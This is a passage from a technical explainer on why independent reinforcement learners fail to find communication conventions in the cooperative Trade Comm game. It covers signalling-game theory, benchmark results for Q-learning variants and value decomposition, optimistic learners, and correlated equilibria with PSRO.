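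The proof requires every player to see the full state of the game, which in Trade Comm would mean seeing both items. It also relies on the players eventually finding a best joint policy by chance. In the idealised version, the guarantee holds only if the rate of experimentation at a good policy is much smaller than one divided by the number of joint policies. Three-item Trade Comm has about 8 × 10²² joint policies, so even if the proof is correct, learning could take too long for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

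### Following the slope of the payoff

Policy-gradient methods shift the probabilities of a player's actions slightly in the direction that raises the average payoff fastest, rather than jumping to a best response. In the usual version, set out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), all players take such a step at once, each following the slope of their own payoff. When the payoff is common, these steps add up to one step up the slope of the shared payoff. Small enough steps then avoid the cycling of Alice and the second Bob, but the players can still stop at a point where the slope is zero.

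The formula for V shows where improvement stops. At silence with random signals, the slope for clearer signals is 0 and the slope for more listening is −1/4. If the players begin with a 10 per cent chance of listening, that chance falls to zero before their signals improve noticeably, and they end with a score of 1/2. If they follow the same rule from x = y = 1/2, with signals still random, the slopes are +1/4 for clearer signals and −1/8 for more listening. The signals then improve quickly enough to make listening worthwhile, and the players reach a perfect score. This second start is generous because the model fixes in advance what the signals would mean. Real learners begin with some listeners inclined to read a signal one way and some the other.

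*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) describes a different way to get stuck. Two players each choose a number, and the best outcome is for both to choose 0. If player 1 starts at 4, iterated best response ends with the players at 4 and −4. The shared benefit has a sharp ridge there, so a player who moves alone lowers it, though the two could raise it by moving together along the ridge to 0. The paper shows that in its setting this cannot happen if the shared benefit is differentiable, meaning it has no such sharp ridges.

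In Trade Comm with exact signals, V is 1/2 + xy/2, a smooth surface on which one-at-a-time improvement can still stop at x = y = 0. Such improvement is guaranteed to reach the maximum of a smooth surface if the surface is also concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. This surface is a saddle. From x = y = 0, changing x or y alone leaves V the same, and V rises only if both change in the same direction.

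In games with several stages, a player must estimate the value of each later situation before choosing a move. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria of a situation have the same value, so there is only one number to learn. When players have identical interests, equilibria can differ in value, as *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) points out, and the usual proof that repeated updates bring the estimates together no longer applies. The paper instead proves convergence by showing that the value estimates can hardly fall during learning. However, they may converge to the value of a mediocre equilibrium.

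### What is proved about signalling games

Mathematicians have studied a simpler relative of Trade Comm in much more detail. In the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver hears the signal and picks an act, and both players score if the act fits the state. Unlike in Trade Comm, information flows only one way, and the game ends with one decision instead of two that must agree.

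*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) analyses players who do little more than repeat what has worked. The sender has an urn for each state, holding balls marked with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, holding balls marked with acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and uses the signal or act marked on it. Both then put their balls back, and after a success each adds another of the same kind.

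Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that these players always end up with a perfect code when there are two states and two signals, all equally likely at the start. Hu and colleagues extend the analysis to any numbers of states and signals, and prove that the expected payoff rises on average and settles down. They also show that if a line joins each state to each signal the players still use for it, the lines eventually form separate clusters. Each cluster contains either one state with one or more signals, or one signal that covers several states. Every arrangement of this kind has some chance of being the final one.

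This explains why players do so well in the two-state game. Two states and two signals can form such clusters only if each state has its own signal. With three of each, one state can take two signals while the other two states share the third, and the players then succeed two times out of three. This is called partial pooling, which means that some of the states share a signal. In general, with M states and M signals, the final payoff is the number of clusters divided by M, and there can be as few as two clusters. A twelve-state game could therefore end with a payoff anywhere from 1/6 to 1, a range similar to the ladder of equilibria in Trade Comm. Huttegger (2007) and Pawlowitsch (2008) studied the equilibria of the same signalling game without a learning process.

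The urn players escape complete silence because one lucky round makes the sender more likely to use the same signal for that state and the receiver more likely to interpret it correctly. The theorem does not cover what happens in Trade Comm, where a lucky deal strengthens two utterances and two requests, and the requests may have succeeded only because they matched the fixed pairing.

Evolutionary models give similar results. Their usual rule, the replicator dynamics, lets a strategy's share of the population grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

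dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[W(Sᵢ) − W(S)]

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy Sᵢ, W(Sᵢ) is its payoff and W(S) is the population's average payoff. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* notes that this rule is a limiting case of reinforcement learning, so its failures are relevant to learners too.

One such failure appears even with only two states, if one is more common than the other. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* reports that populations then often end in complete pooling, where signals carry no information and everyone acts as if the more common state holds. If that state occurs nine times in ten, players who ignore signals already succeed nine times in ten. Individuals who use signals lose out when they act on the uninformative ones sent by the rest. Trade Comm deals its items uniformly, so players have no likelier item to bet on, but a player who is alone in acting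 on signals still loses out in the same way.

Mistakes can help prevent a population from stopping early. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* discusses a model by Nowak and colleagues in which successful communicators have more children, and the children learn their parents' signals with some errors. Many simulated populations stop at partial pooling. The paper adds that this happens less often when errors are more frequent, because errors move a population out of a state it would otherwise have stayed in. Random tie-breaking also moves Alice and Bob out of such a state.

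In this literature, a run reported as converged may have settled on a poor equilibrium. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) sorts games with two states, two signals and two acts into seven families and runs simple learning rules on them from random starts. It counts a run as converged if it reaches the game's set of equilibria. In a game with both an informative and a pooling equilibrium, a run that ends without any communication can therefore count as converged.

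### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Finding the best joint policy is too hard for common-payoff games in general, which might explain why learners fail. Chu and Halpern prove their NP-completeness result by encoding a logic puzzle called 3SAT in a two-player game. 3SAT gives a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C" and asks for a way to set the letters true or false that satisfies every clause.

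The game is built from a 3SAT puzzle. Chance picks a clause and one of its three entries. Player 1 sees only which letter is in that entry and declares the letter true or false. Player 2 sees only the clause and picks one of its entries. Both receive 3 if player 2 picks the entry chance chose and player 1's declaration makes that entry true, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 can match chance only one time in three, so the average payoff is at most 1. It can reach 1 exactly when player 1's declarations solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding the best joint policy would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and no method that does so is known. The problem stays hard even if each player is never unsure between more than three possibilities, but it becomes easy without the opening chance move.

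That result measures difficulty against the size of the full game tree. A Dec-POMDP describes a game much more compactly, by its rules, and the problem is NEXP-complete when measured against the size of that description. Sokota and colleagues credit this result to Bernstein and colleagues (2000), and its extension to nearly optimal policies to Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003). A policy must give an action for every history a player might have seen, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the game, so even reading a proposed solution can take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no fast solution method, whereas for NP-complete problems this is a well-supported conjecture.

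These results concern the worst games in a very large class, so they don't make Trade Comm hard. Learners fail at both Trade Comm and the climbing game because of how they search. Trade Comm has a simple solution, in which each player names their own item and then asks for the one the other player named. A person finds it by noticing that there are as many signals as items, which a general-purpose learner has no reason to look for. The climbing game is even easier, since anyone can find the payoff of 11 by looking at nine numbers, but most of the plain Q-learners missed it.

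Worst-case hardness explains why nobody can offer a general replacement that is both fast and certain to come close to the best joint policy. In the thesis, Sokota also gives the sceptic's reply that a method with no guarantee may still be the better one to run if every method with such a guarantee is intolerably slow on some games.

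## How independent learners score, and what modified learners add

In 2021, Sokota and colleagues tested five learning methods on Trade Comm with twelve items and twelve utterances. In all five, each player learns a separate policy from the shared reward, and four of the methods also correct for a problem that arises when partners learn at the same time. None of the methods found a perfect convention in any of its 32 runs.

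### The five methods

Independent Q-learning has no correction. After each move, a player changes one entry in their table of estimates, Q(s, a), for action a after observing s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and δ is the gap between what the player has just found and the old estimate. Judging an utterance by the best request that can follow it keeps a player's own later experiments from affecting the estimate, but the partner's experiments still affect it, as *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. If Bob makes a random request in one deal out of ten, Alice's estimates for her best requests fall by about a tenth.

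Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed in 2007, takes smaller steps for bad news than for good. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the rule with two learning rates, where β is smaller than α:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ if δ > 0, and Q(s, a) + β · δ otherwise

The idea is that a good action often fails only because a teammate was experimenting. In the climbing game, suppose β is a tenth of α and Bob plays at random. With small steps, Alice's estimates for a0, a1 and a2 settle near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so she prefers a0, whereas an ordinary learner would prefer a2. The same calculation leads Bob to b0, and they earn 11.

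In Trade Comm, the same rule changes much less. If a request wins with probability w against a Bob who is not changing, its hysteretic estimate settles at

w / (w + (β/α)(1 − w))

This estimate rises with w, so the requests keep the order they would have had anyway. A request that wins one time in twelve gets an inflated estimate of 0.48, but one that never wins stays at 0. The small steps matter only while Bob is changing, when they make Alice slow to give up on a request that used to win. This helps her keep a promising code through a few bad deals, but it also makes her keep an obsolete one through many.

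The third method is an actor-critic with a central critic. The actor is a player's policy, stored as probabilities, and the critic estimates how good each outcome is. Sokota's thesis gives the direction in which each player's policy moves as

(slope of log π(a | s)) × (q(w, a₁, a₂) − v(w))

where π(a | s) is the probability of the player's action, w is now the full state of the game, including both items, and a₁ and a₂ are both players' actions. The critic uses this full information only in training, so the players can still act separately afterwards. It helps Alice distinguish an unlucky deal from a bad choice. But even a perfectly accurate critic cannot give her signals a purpose while Bob ignores them.

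Value decomposition networks assume that the team's value is a sum of one term per player, Q₁(s₁, a₁) + Q₂(s₂, a₂), and fit this sum to the shared reward. Each player can then maximise their own term independently. This works well when the players earn points separately. In a game called Fetch, the team gets 3 points when a player picks something up and 5 when a player returns it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reports that the learned terms largely separated one player's points from the other's, although both players received the same reward for every pickup and return.

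Trade Comm's reward is a product, and a sum can fail to match it even for a very simple convention. Suppose there are two items and both players always ask for their own kind. Two lamps or two kettles pay 1, and a mixed deal pays 0. The sum would have to satisfy

Q₁(lamp) + Q₂(lamp) = 1 and Q₁(kettle) + Q₂(kettle) = 1

Q₁(lamp) + Q₂(kettle) = 0 and Q₁(kettle) + Q₂(lamp) = 0

Both lines contain the same four numbers, but the first adds up to 2 and the second to 0. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for the XOR game, where the two people avoid each other in a two-room house. The proof covers every decomposition in which the players' separate best actions must together make up the best joint action, including more flexible successors such as QMIX and QPLEX.

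A sum can still represent a perfect convention. Once both players know both items, it can assign 1 to two correct requests and 0 to one correct request. Its only error is to value two wrong requests at −1 instead of 0, which does no harm. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) reports something similar in a two-player game with three states. An additive learner failed there when it sampled all its actions at random, but succeeded when it explored only half the time, because its estimates then became accurate around the best policy. So the difficulty in Trade Comm is more likely to be reaching a good convention than keeping one.

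The simplified action decoder, or SAD, keeps one player's experiments from confusing the other. Suppose Alice holds the lamp and normally signals red, but tries green. If Bob is an independent learner, he cannot tell this from a green that she meant. With SAD, Alice also announces, during training only, that her preferred signal was red. SAD keeps the Q-learning update rule and changes only what Bob observes. The players don't need the announcement after training because they no longer experiment, so Bob always receives Alice's preferred signal.

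Sokota suspects that this backfires in Trade Comm. An utterance there affects only what the partner does next, so Alice tries green mainly to see how Bob reacts. If Bob has just learned that she would normally have said red, he may react to that instead.

### The scores in Trade Comm

Sokota and colleagues used tables rather than neural networks for all five methods, because tables had done better in preliminary tests. They tried five starting values for the exploration rate and five for the learning rate, from 0.1 to 0.5, and reduced both steadily towards zero over 100 million games. Training lasted 24 hours, or as many as 100 million games. Each run's score is the score of the best joint policy it found, so a method still gets credit for a good convention that it later loses.

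The table gives the results and those from the Tiny Hanabi Suite, a set of six much smaller games. In Trade Comm, players who coordinate on nothing can earn 1/144 (about 0.007), and those who follow a silent convention earn 1/12 (about 0.083).

| Method | Perfect conventions in 32 Trade Comm runs | Trade Comm score | Tiny Hanabi games solved, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0 | Well above 1/144 | 3 |
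| Hysteretic Q-learning | 0 | Well above 1/144 | 4 |
| Actor-critic with a central critic | 0 | Barely above 1/144 | 1 |
| Value decomposition networks | 0 | Barely above 1/144 | 4 |
| Simplified action decoder | 0 | Well above 1/144 | 4 |

Players trained with a central critic or value decomposition apparently failed even to agree on a fixed pairing of items, which would have earned them twelve times the uncoordinated score. Sokota and colleagues attribute the failure of value decomposition to its additive assumption. For the central critic, they suggest that policies that choose at random are poorly suited to a game with such rare rewards. If each player makes the right request half the time, independently of the other, they win only a quarter of the deals.

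The other three methods did not settle on conventions without communication. Sokota's earlier thesis reports 32 runs each of independent Q-learning and SAD on the fifteen-item game, with 50 to 70 million games per run. Neither method reached a perfect score, but the chart of their results has a scale from 0.5 to 1, while players who communicated nothing would score 0.067. To score above 0.5 with fifteen items, each player must distinguish at least eight groups. These learners therefore developed much of a code but did not complete it.

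A nearly complete code can be hard to finish. Suppose Bob names all fifteen of his items exactly, while Alice uses one signal for both the lamp and the kettle and leaves another unused. They can win 14 deals out of every 15. To win the rest, Alice has to start using the spare signal for one of the two items, say the kettle, and Bob has to read it that way. If he reads it as a clock, she loses by trying it, and he has no reason to change his reading of a signal she sends only by accident.

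The twelve-item learners probably had enough training games. Each player's table has 12 × 12 × 12 × 144 = 248,832 entries for requests, so 100 million games allow about 400 visits to each on average. Early on, however, the players learn little from most of those visits. When Alice offers her lamp for a clock, the trade succeeds only if Bob holds the clock and picks the matching request out of 144. If he chooses at random, this happens once in 1,728 tries. Early luck therefore strongly influences which code the players start to build. The game can be solved, since a planner that reasons from what both players know solved it in most of its runs.

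### Deep networks on ten items

Sokota and colleagues also tested two standard deep learning methods on a version with ten items and ten utterances. Deep Q-networks, or DQN, replace the table of Q-learning with a neural network and learn from batches of stored experience. Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, trains a policy together with a critic, and here each player had their own. They ran 320 combinations of settings for DQN and 90 for A2C, three times each, with 5 million steps per run. The whole sweep took about 45 hours.

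The best DQN players earned about 0.12, and no A2C players earned more than 0.01. A silent convention earns 0.10 in this game, so the best of 960 DQN runs won about two more deals in a hundred than that. Taken at face value, a score above 0.10 means both players conveyed something, but they could have earned 0.20 if each had distinguished just two groups of items. The A2C players did no better than two people who offer the items they hold and guess the rest.

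The runs in this sweep lasted only five million steps, which is at most a twentieth of the number of games the tabular learners could play, and random players win only one game in 10,000. Ordinary deep learners failed badly with this little training, but the sweep does not show how well they would do with twenty times as much experience, or with the better methods and larger networks that have appeared since.

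### Six smaller games

In Trade Comm, it is hard to separate bad luck in exploration from a flaw in the method. The Tiny Hanabi Suite, created by Neil Burch and Nolan Bard, makes this easier because its games are small enough to solve by checking every possibility. Each player gets a card. Player 1 chooses an action, player 2 sees it and then chooses an action, and a table gives their shared payoff. Player 1's action affects the payoff and can also reveal player 1's card to player 2.

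Game E has two cards and three actions for each player. In this table, each cell gives the payoffs when player 2 answers a, b or c:

| Player 1's card and action | Player 2 holds card i | Player 2 holds card ii |
|---|---|---|
| Card I, action A | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Card I, action B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| Card I, action C | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Card II, action A | 0, 0, 10 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Card II, action B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
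| Card II, action C | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |

The players can always earn 10 if player 1 plays C with card I and A with card II, because player 2 then knows both cards and can pick the right answer. But they can earn 8 without communicating if player 1 plays B and player 2 answers b. Against a player 2 who answers at random, B earns 5.33 on average and the other actions at most 3.33, so player 1 tends to learn B early. If player 2 then answers b to everything, player 1 would earn 0 by signalling, so the players keep earning 8.

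For each method in the 2021 comparison, settings were chosen from nine combinations, and the results are averages over 32 runs. The counts in the earlier table suggest that the corrections help a little, but results in Sokota's thesis show that a difference of one game is not strong evidence. Sokota first ran every setting 30 times and counted a game as solved only if all 30 runs ended with an optimal joint policy. At their best settings, SAD and independent Q-learning with value decomposition each solved five games, and plain independent Q-learning solved four. When Sokota repeated the runs with the chosen settings, the first two methods each solved four games and plain independent Q-learning solved three. Scores tend to fall on a repeat like this because the best of several noisy results is usually due partly to luck.

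In game C, where each player has two cards and two actions, no independent or modified learner in the thesis succeeded on all 30 runs at any setting. Sokota also found that adding value decomposition to SAD reduced the number of games solved in the first round from five to three, with each method at its best settings.

Value decomposition also shows how poorly results on these small games carry over to Trade Comm. It did as well as any of the five methods on them but was one of the two worst on Trade Comm. The small games have few actions and pay something for many outcomes, whereas Trade Comm pays nothing unless both players choose the right request out of 144.

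Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report more success with both kinds of game in *Configurable Mirror Descent*. Their method moves each policy towards actions with higher payoffs and penalises large departures from earlier policies. It goes through the whole game tree at every step, so it doesn't rely on finding rewards by chance. It found nearly optimal joint policies in three Tiny Hanabi games and converged to an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-item Trade Comm.

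That last result does not show whether the players communicated. Li and colleagues class Trade Comm as a competitive game, and their main measure for it adds up what each player could gain by switching policy alone. This total is zero for a perfect convention, and also for one in which the players communicate nothing. They also measure the players' combined reward and describe their method as competitive with or better than the others they tried, but that does not by itself show that it reached the maximum reward.

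Updating by exact averages can even be a handicap here. If both players start with uniformly random policies, nothing distinguishes red from green or Bob's lamp from his kettle, so every update treats each pair alike and no code can form. The players learn to offer what they hold and keep guessing the rest, which earns 1/4 in the two-item game and is also a Nash equilibrium. Small random differences in the starting policies remove this obstacle, and learning from samples introduces such differences automatically.

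### Rewarding speaking and listening

A player gains nothing by sending clearer signals if the other player ignores them, and a player who acts on random signals does worse than one who ignores them. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) adds training rewards for signalling clearly and for listening, so that either player has a reason to start before the other does.

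The reward for speaking builds on mutual information, a measure of how much a message reveals about what the speaker has seen:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H is entropy, or unpredictability, m is the message and x is the speaker's experience. The speaker should use many different messages overall, but a predictable one in each situation. Maximising this quantity directly gave poor results. Eccles and colleagues instead reward a high H(m) and an H(m | x) close to a target, usually about half its maximum. In twelve-item Trade Comm, a speaker who hit that target would be about as unpredictable, for each item, as someone choosing evenly among three or four utterances. The game's own reward would have to reduce the remaining unpredictability.

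To encourage listening, the program rewards the listener when its action probabilities differ greatly from an estimate of what they would have been without the message. This gives the listener credit for any reaction, even a wrong one, and most reactions are useless. The reward is meant to give the speaker someone to influence.

Eccles and colleagues first tried this on a task with handwritten digits. The speaker sees one digit and sends one of 20 messages, and the listener sees another digit and has to name the sum. Without communication, the best possible average reward is 0.1. They ran each version 50 times and counted a run as good if its final reward exceeded 0.2. In their second test, Treasure Hunt, one player can find a treasure but not reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search for it. They counted a run of this game as good if its final reward exceeded 13, the highest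 final reward in 50 runs without a message channel.

| Added reward | Good runs, digit sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average final reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Speaking | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The order of events in the digit task also fitted the explanation. The speaker's possible gain from communicating rose before the listener's with the reward for listening, and after it with the reward for speaking.

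Of the remedies for learners, this one targets the failure to communicate most directly, but Eccles and colleagues did not test it on Trade Comm. That game requires both players to speak and listen, whereas in the digit task only one player speaks and only the other acts. Their players still got stuck at partial codes. In Treasure Hunt, the finder often reported on just one tunnel and left the partner to search the others. The tabular learners in Trade Comm seem to have stopped at a similar stage, so the added rewards might do more for the deep learners, which barely communicated at all.

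### Updating or acting in sequence

Players can also update their policies one after another. Fu and colleagues note that Kuba and colleagues proposed such sequential updates in 2022, with a guarantee that the team's payoff never falls. Alternating maximisation has the same guarantee, but it can still stay at a silent convention forever.

Fu and colleagues also show that, without such an ordering, players with separate policies can learn one of the two perfect solutions to the XOR game in small steps. Two players who share one policy cannot average more than 1/2, because each picks the first action with the same probability. The proof for separate policies relies on the fact that a slightly better joint policy is always nearby unless the players already have a perfect one. Trade Comm lacks this property, as its silent conventions show.

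Fu and colleagues' autoregressive policies change the order in which players act, not the order in which they learn. Player 1 acts first, and player 2's policy takes that action as an input. In the XOR game, player 2 can then choose the opposite action, so a single joint policy can use both solutions. Fu and colleagues tested their proposals on the XOR game, a grid game called Bridge, combat tasks in StarCraft and a football simulator. They did not test them on Trade Comm, where the method would break the rules because Bob would see Alice's private request, which names her item. He would then no longer need to understand her signal.

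### Optimism since 2021

Hysteretic learning is one of several methods that give bad results less weight. Lenient learners discount low rewards, particularly early in training, and other methods track the best result and disregard the rest. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses networks of this last kind to choose which actions to explore. The networks raise their estimates when a return is higher than expected and leave them unchanged when it is lower.

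Such strong optimism suits games in which only a partner's mistake can spoil a good action, but in Trade Comm the random deal of items can spoil one too. Suppose Alice holds the lamp and Bob's signals are still random. Any request she makes will eventually succeed, because at some point Bob will hold the item she wants and ask for her lamp. If she remembers only the best result, all twelve requests end up with an estimate of 1, and she cannot choose between them. Eccles and colleagues mention the same limit for an early optimistic method by Lauer and Riedmiller, which finds optimal policies in deterministic games but does not easily extend to games with chance.

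Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a milder form with a firmer mathematical basis. Their learner replaces the ordinary average payoff with

(1/c) · log(average of e^(c × payoff))

where c sets the degree of optimism. High payoffs count for more as c grows, and the formula approaches the ordinary average as c approaches 0.

The first test of optimistic learning used a small grid where the best position carries a penalty of 10 if one player strays, and a worse position is safe. Ordinary learners mostly ended at the safe position and optimistic learners at the best one. In a second test, two players had to keep a ball centred on a table that they tilted together. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and plain decentralised Q-learning 167.1. The lead over hysteretic learning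 is smaller than the variation between runs, so only the grid result shows a clear escape from a poor equilibrium.

Neither test resembles Trade Comm, where this kind of optimism would change little. A request that wins with probability w yields a reward of 1 or 0, so the average inside the logarithm is 1 + w(e^c − 1). This average increases linearly with w, so the request that wins most often still ranks highest for any c. The players in Zhang and colleagues' model also see the full state of the game, which would make signalling unnecessary in Trade Comm.

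Newer forms of value decomposition have improved on the 2021 versions in some small games. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) compares several on a two-player game with three actions per player. QMIX settled on an inferior pair of actions, and value decomposition networks could not estimate the inferior payoffs accurately. QPLEX and two new methods that combine several decompositions found the best pair. However, the game has only nine payoffs to sample, and neither player has to communicate anything to the other.

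The 2021 scores therefore cover only five older methods and don't show how well a current learner could do in Trade Comm. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that their optimistic learner can settle on a deterministic joint policy if and only if that policy is a Nash equilibrium. A deterministic partner has only one possible action in each situation, so the optimistic value equals the ordinary one. Optimism can steer players away from a poor equilibrium while they are still experimenting, but it gives them no reason to leave once they have settled into one.

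## Correlated equilibria and the population algorithm that samples them

The learners in the last section keep one policy per player and overwrite it as they improve. A population method keeps every policy it has found and trains new ones against a mixture of the old ones. The choice of mixture matters in Trade Comm because a policy that follows one convention can be worthless with a partner that follows another. Marris and colleagues therefore draw the players' policies as a pair instead of separately, using a rule based on correlated equilibrium, a game theory concept from 1974.

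### Traffic lights

Alice and Bob drive up to a crossing from different sides. Getting through is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10 to each of them. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob goes | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Alice waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11, independently of the other. On average, they then crash in 1 of every 121 meetings and both wait in 100, and each earns 0, the same as a driver who always waits.

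A traffic light does better by showing green to one driver, chosen by a fair coin flip, and red to the other, so each earns 1/2 on average. Neither driver gains by disobeying it. If Alice sees green, she knows that Bob sees red, so she gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting. If she sees red, she gets 0 by waiting and −10 by going.

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the general idea, now called correlated equilibrium (CE). A trusted device draws one action for each player from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their own part. Let σ(a, b) be the probability that it recommends a to Alice and b to Bob, and let G(a, b) be Alice's payoff when they comply. The distribution is a CE if, for every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

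Σ_b σ(a, b) · [G(a′, b) − G(a, b)] ≤ 0

and the same holds for Bob with the roles exchanged. The sum runs over everything Bob might be doing when Alice's recommendation is a. It measures what she would gain by answering that recommendation with a′.

Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, studied a wider class of schemes that includes the one now called coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Here Alice must decide whether to obey before she sees her recommendation. Her only alternative is to ignore the device and always play the same a′, so the condition is

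Σ_a Σ_b σ(a, b) · [G(a′, b) − G(a, b)] ≤ 0

for every a′. Adding up the CE inequalities over all recommendations a gives this one, so every CE is also a CCE. The two coincide when each player has only two actions, as Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, point out. Telling them apart takes a larger game, such as this one from Moulin and Vial's work:

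| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Alice: middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only CE is top and left, where both earn 3. Suppose a device picks one of the three cells on the diagonal, each with probability 1/3. Each player then averages 4. A player who opts out in advance averages at most 8/3, so this distribution is a CCE. It isn't a CE, because when Alice is told to play bottom, she knows Bob will play right, and she would rather play top for 4 than bottom for 2.

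People tend to follow a device's recommendations when the device is a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray describe an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich on Chicken, a game much like the crossing, in which subjects followed about 75 per cent of the recommendations from such devices and 53 per cent of those from other devices.

In games like these, correlation can give everyone a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium does. It can't do this in a common-payoff game, because the best joint policy is already a Nash equilibrium and randomising can't improve on it. The device also can't help Alice and Bob guess each other's items in Trade Comm, at least in the form Marris and colleagues use, where it recommends a whole policy to each player before the items are dealt. It is useful there during training, when it keeps compatible policies together.

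### Two conventions that don't mix

Take the game with two items, a lamp and a kettle. In convention 1, both players use red for the lamp and green for the kettle. In convention 2, the colours are the other way round. In both, each player asks for the item the other has named. If Alice follows convention 1 and Bob follows convention 2, each misreads every signal and they lose every deal. The payoffs of these four policies form a small meta-game:

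| | Bob uses convention 1 | Bob uses convention 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses convention 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice uses convention 2 | 0 | 1 |

If each player tosses their own coin to choose a convention, they mismatch half the time and earn 1/2 on average. If a single coin decides for both, Alice's policy for convention 1 is always paired with Bob's policy for convention 1, and they earn 1. Each player still uses each convention half the time, so the gain comes only from the pairing. With ten conventions that clash in this way, players who each pick one at random would match only one time in ten.

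If Alice and Bob each flip a separate coin to choose a convention, the result is also a Nash equilibrium, both in this table and in the full two-item game. Whatever signal Alice sends, Bob misreads it under one of the two conventions, so no policy of hers can win more than half the deals. The same limit applies to Bob, since Alice is equally likely to be using either convention. A method that looked only for equilibria could settle on this mixture even with both perfect conventions already in its collection.

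### Good and poor equilibria in one set

Both inequalities are linear in the probabilities σ(a, b), so the distributions that satisfy them form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is therefore also a correlated equilibrium. Farina (2024) explains in *Setting and equilibria* that Nash equilibria are the special case in which the players' draws are independent. A mixture of two Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium. The shared coin, for example, alternates between two Nash equilibria in a way that players drawing independently can't reproduce.

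For the two conventions, the CE inequalities hold exactly when neither mismatched pair is more likely than either matched pair. The distributions that meet this condition form a polytope with five corners.

| Both use 1 | Alice 1, Bob 2 | Alice 2, Bob 1 | Both use 2 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
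| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Flipping a shared coin gives the point halfway between the first two corners, and flipping separate coins gives the last corner. Equilibria of this table can therefore have any expected payoff from 1/2 to 1. The polytope for the whole of Trade Comm extends to lower payoffs because it contains every Nash equilibrium of the game, including the silent conventions and the equilibria worth 0. Correlation adds more equilibria, but the problem of choosing a good one remains.

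Farina notes that when the payoff table fits in a computer, linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, can find a CE or CCE in time polynomial in the size of the table. It can also find the one with the highest payoff. The full table for Trade Comm is far too large for this, so population methods work with a small part of it and add rows and columns as they go.

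### Policy-space response oracles

The standard population method is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It runs as a loop:

1. Give each player a pool with one starting policy, such as uniformly random play.
2. Play every policy in Alice's pool against every policy in Bob's, and record the average payoffs in a table. This is the meta-game.
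3. Use a rule, the meta-solver, to choose a distribution over each player's pool.
4. For each player, compute a best response to the distribution over the other player's pool. The response can be any policy in the full game.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2.

The "oracle" in the name is the program that computes the best response. It can be an exact search of the game tree in a small game, but in a larger one it is usually a reinforcement learner.

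Several older methods are the same loop with different meta-solvers. PSRO becomes iterated best response if all the weight goes on the newest policy, fictitious play if all past policies get equal weight, and double oracle if the weights are a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game. Double oracle finds an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in other games a response to one equilibrium can fit that equilibrium too closely, so they keep some weight on every policy in the pool.

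Ordinary PSRO gives each player a separate distribution, so it cannot represent the shared coin. In the two-convention game, it can only put all the weight on one convention or mix both, which produces mismatches.

### Joint distributions and two best responses

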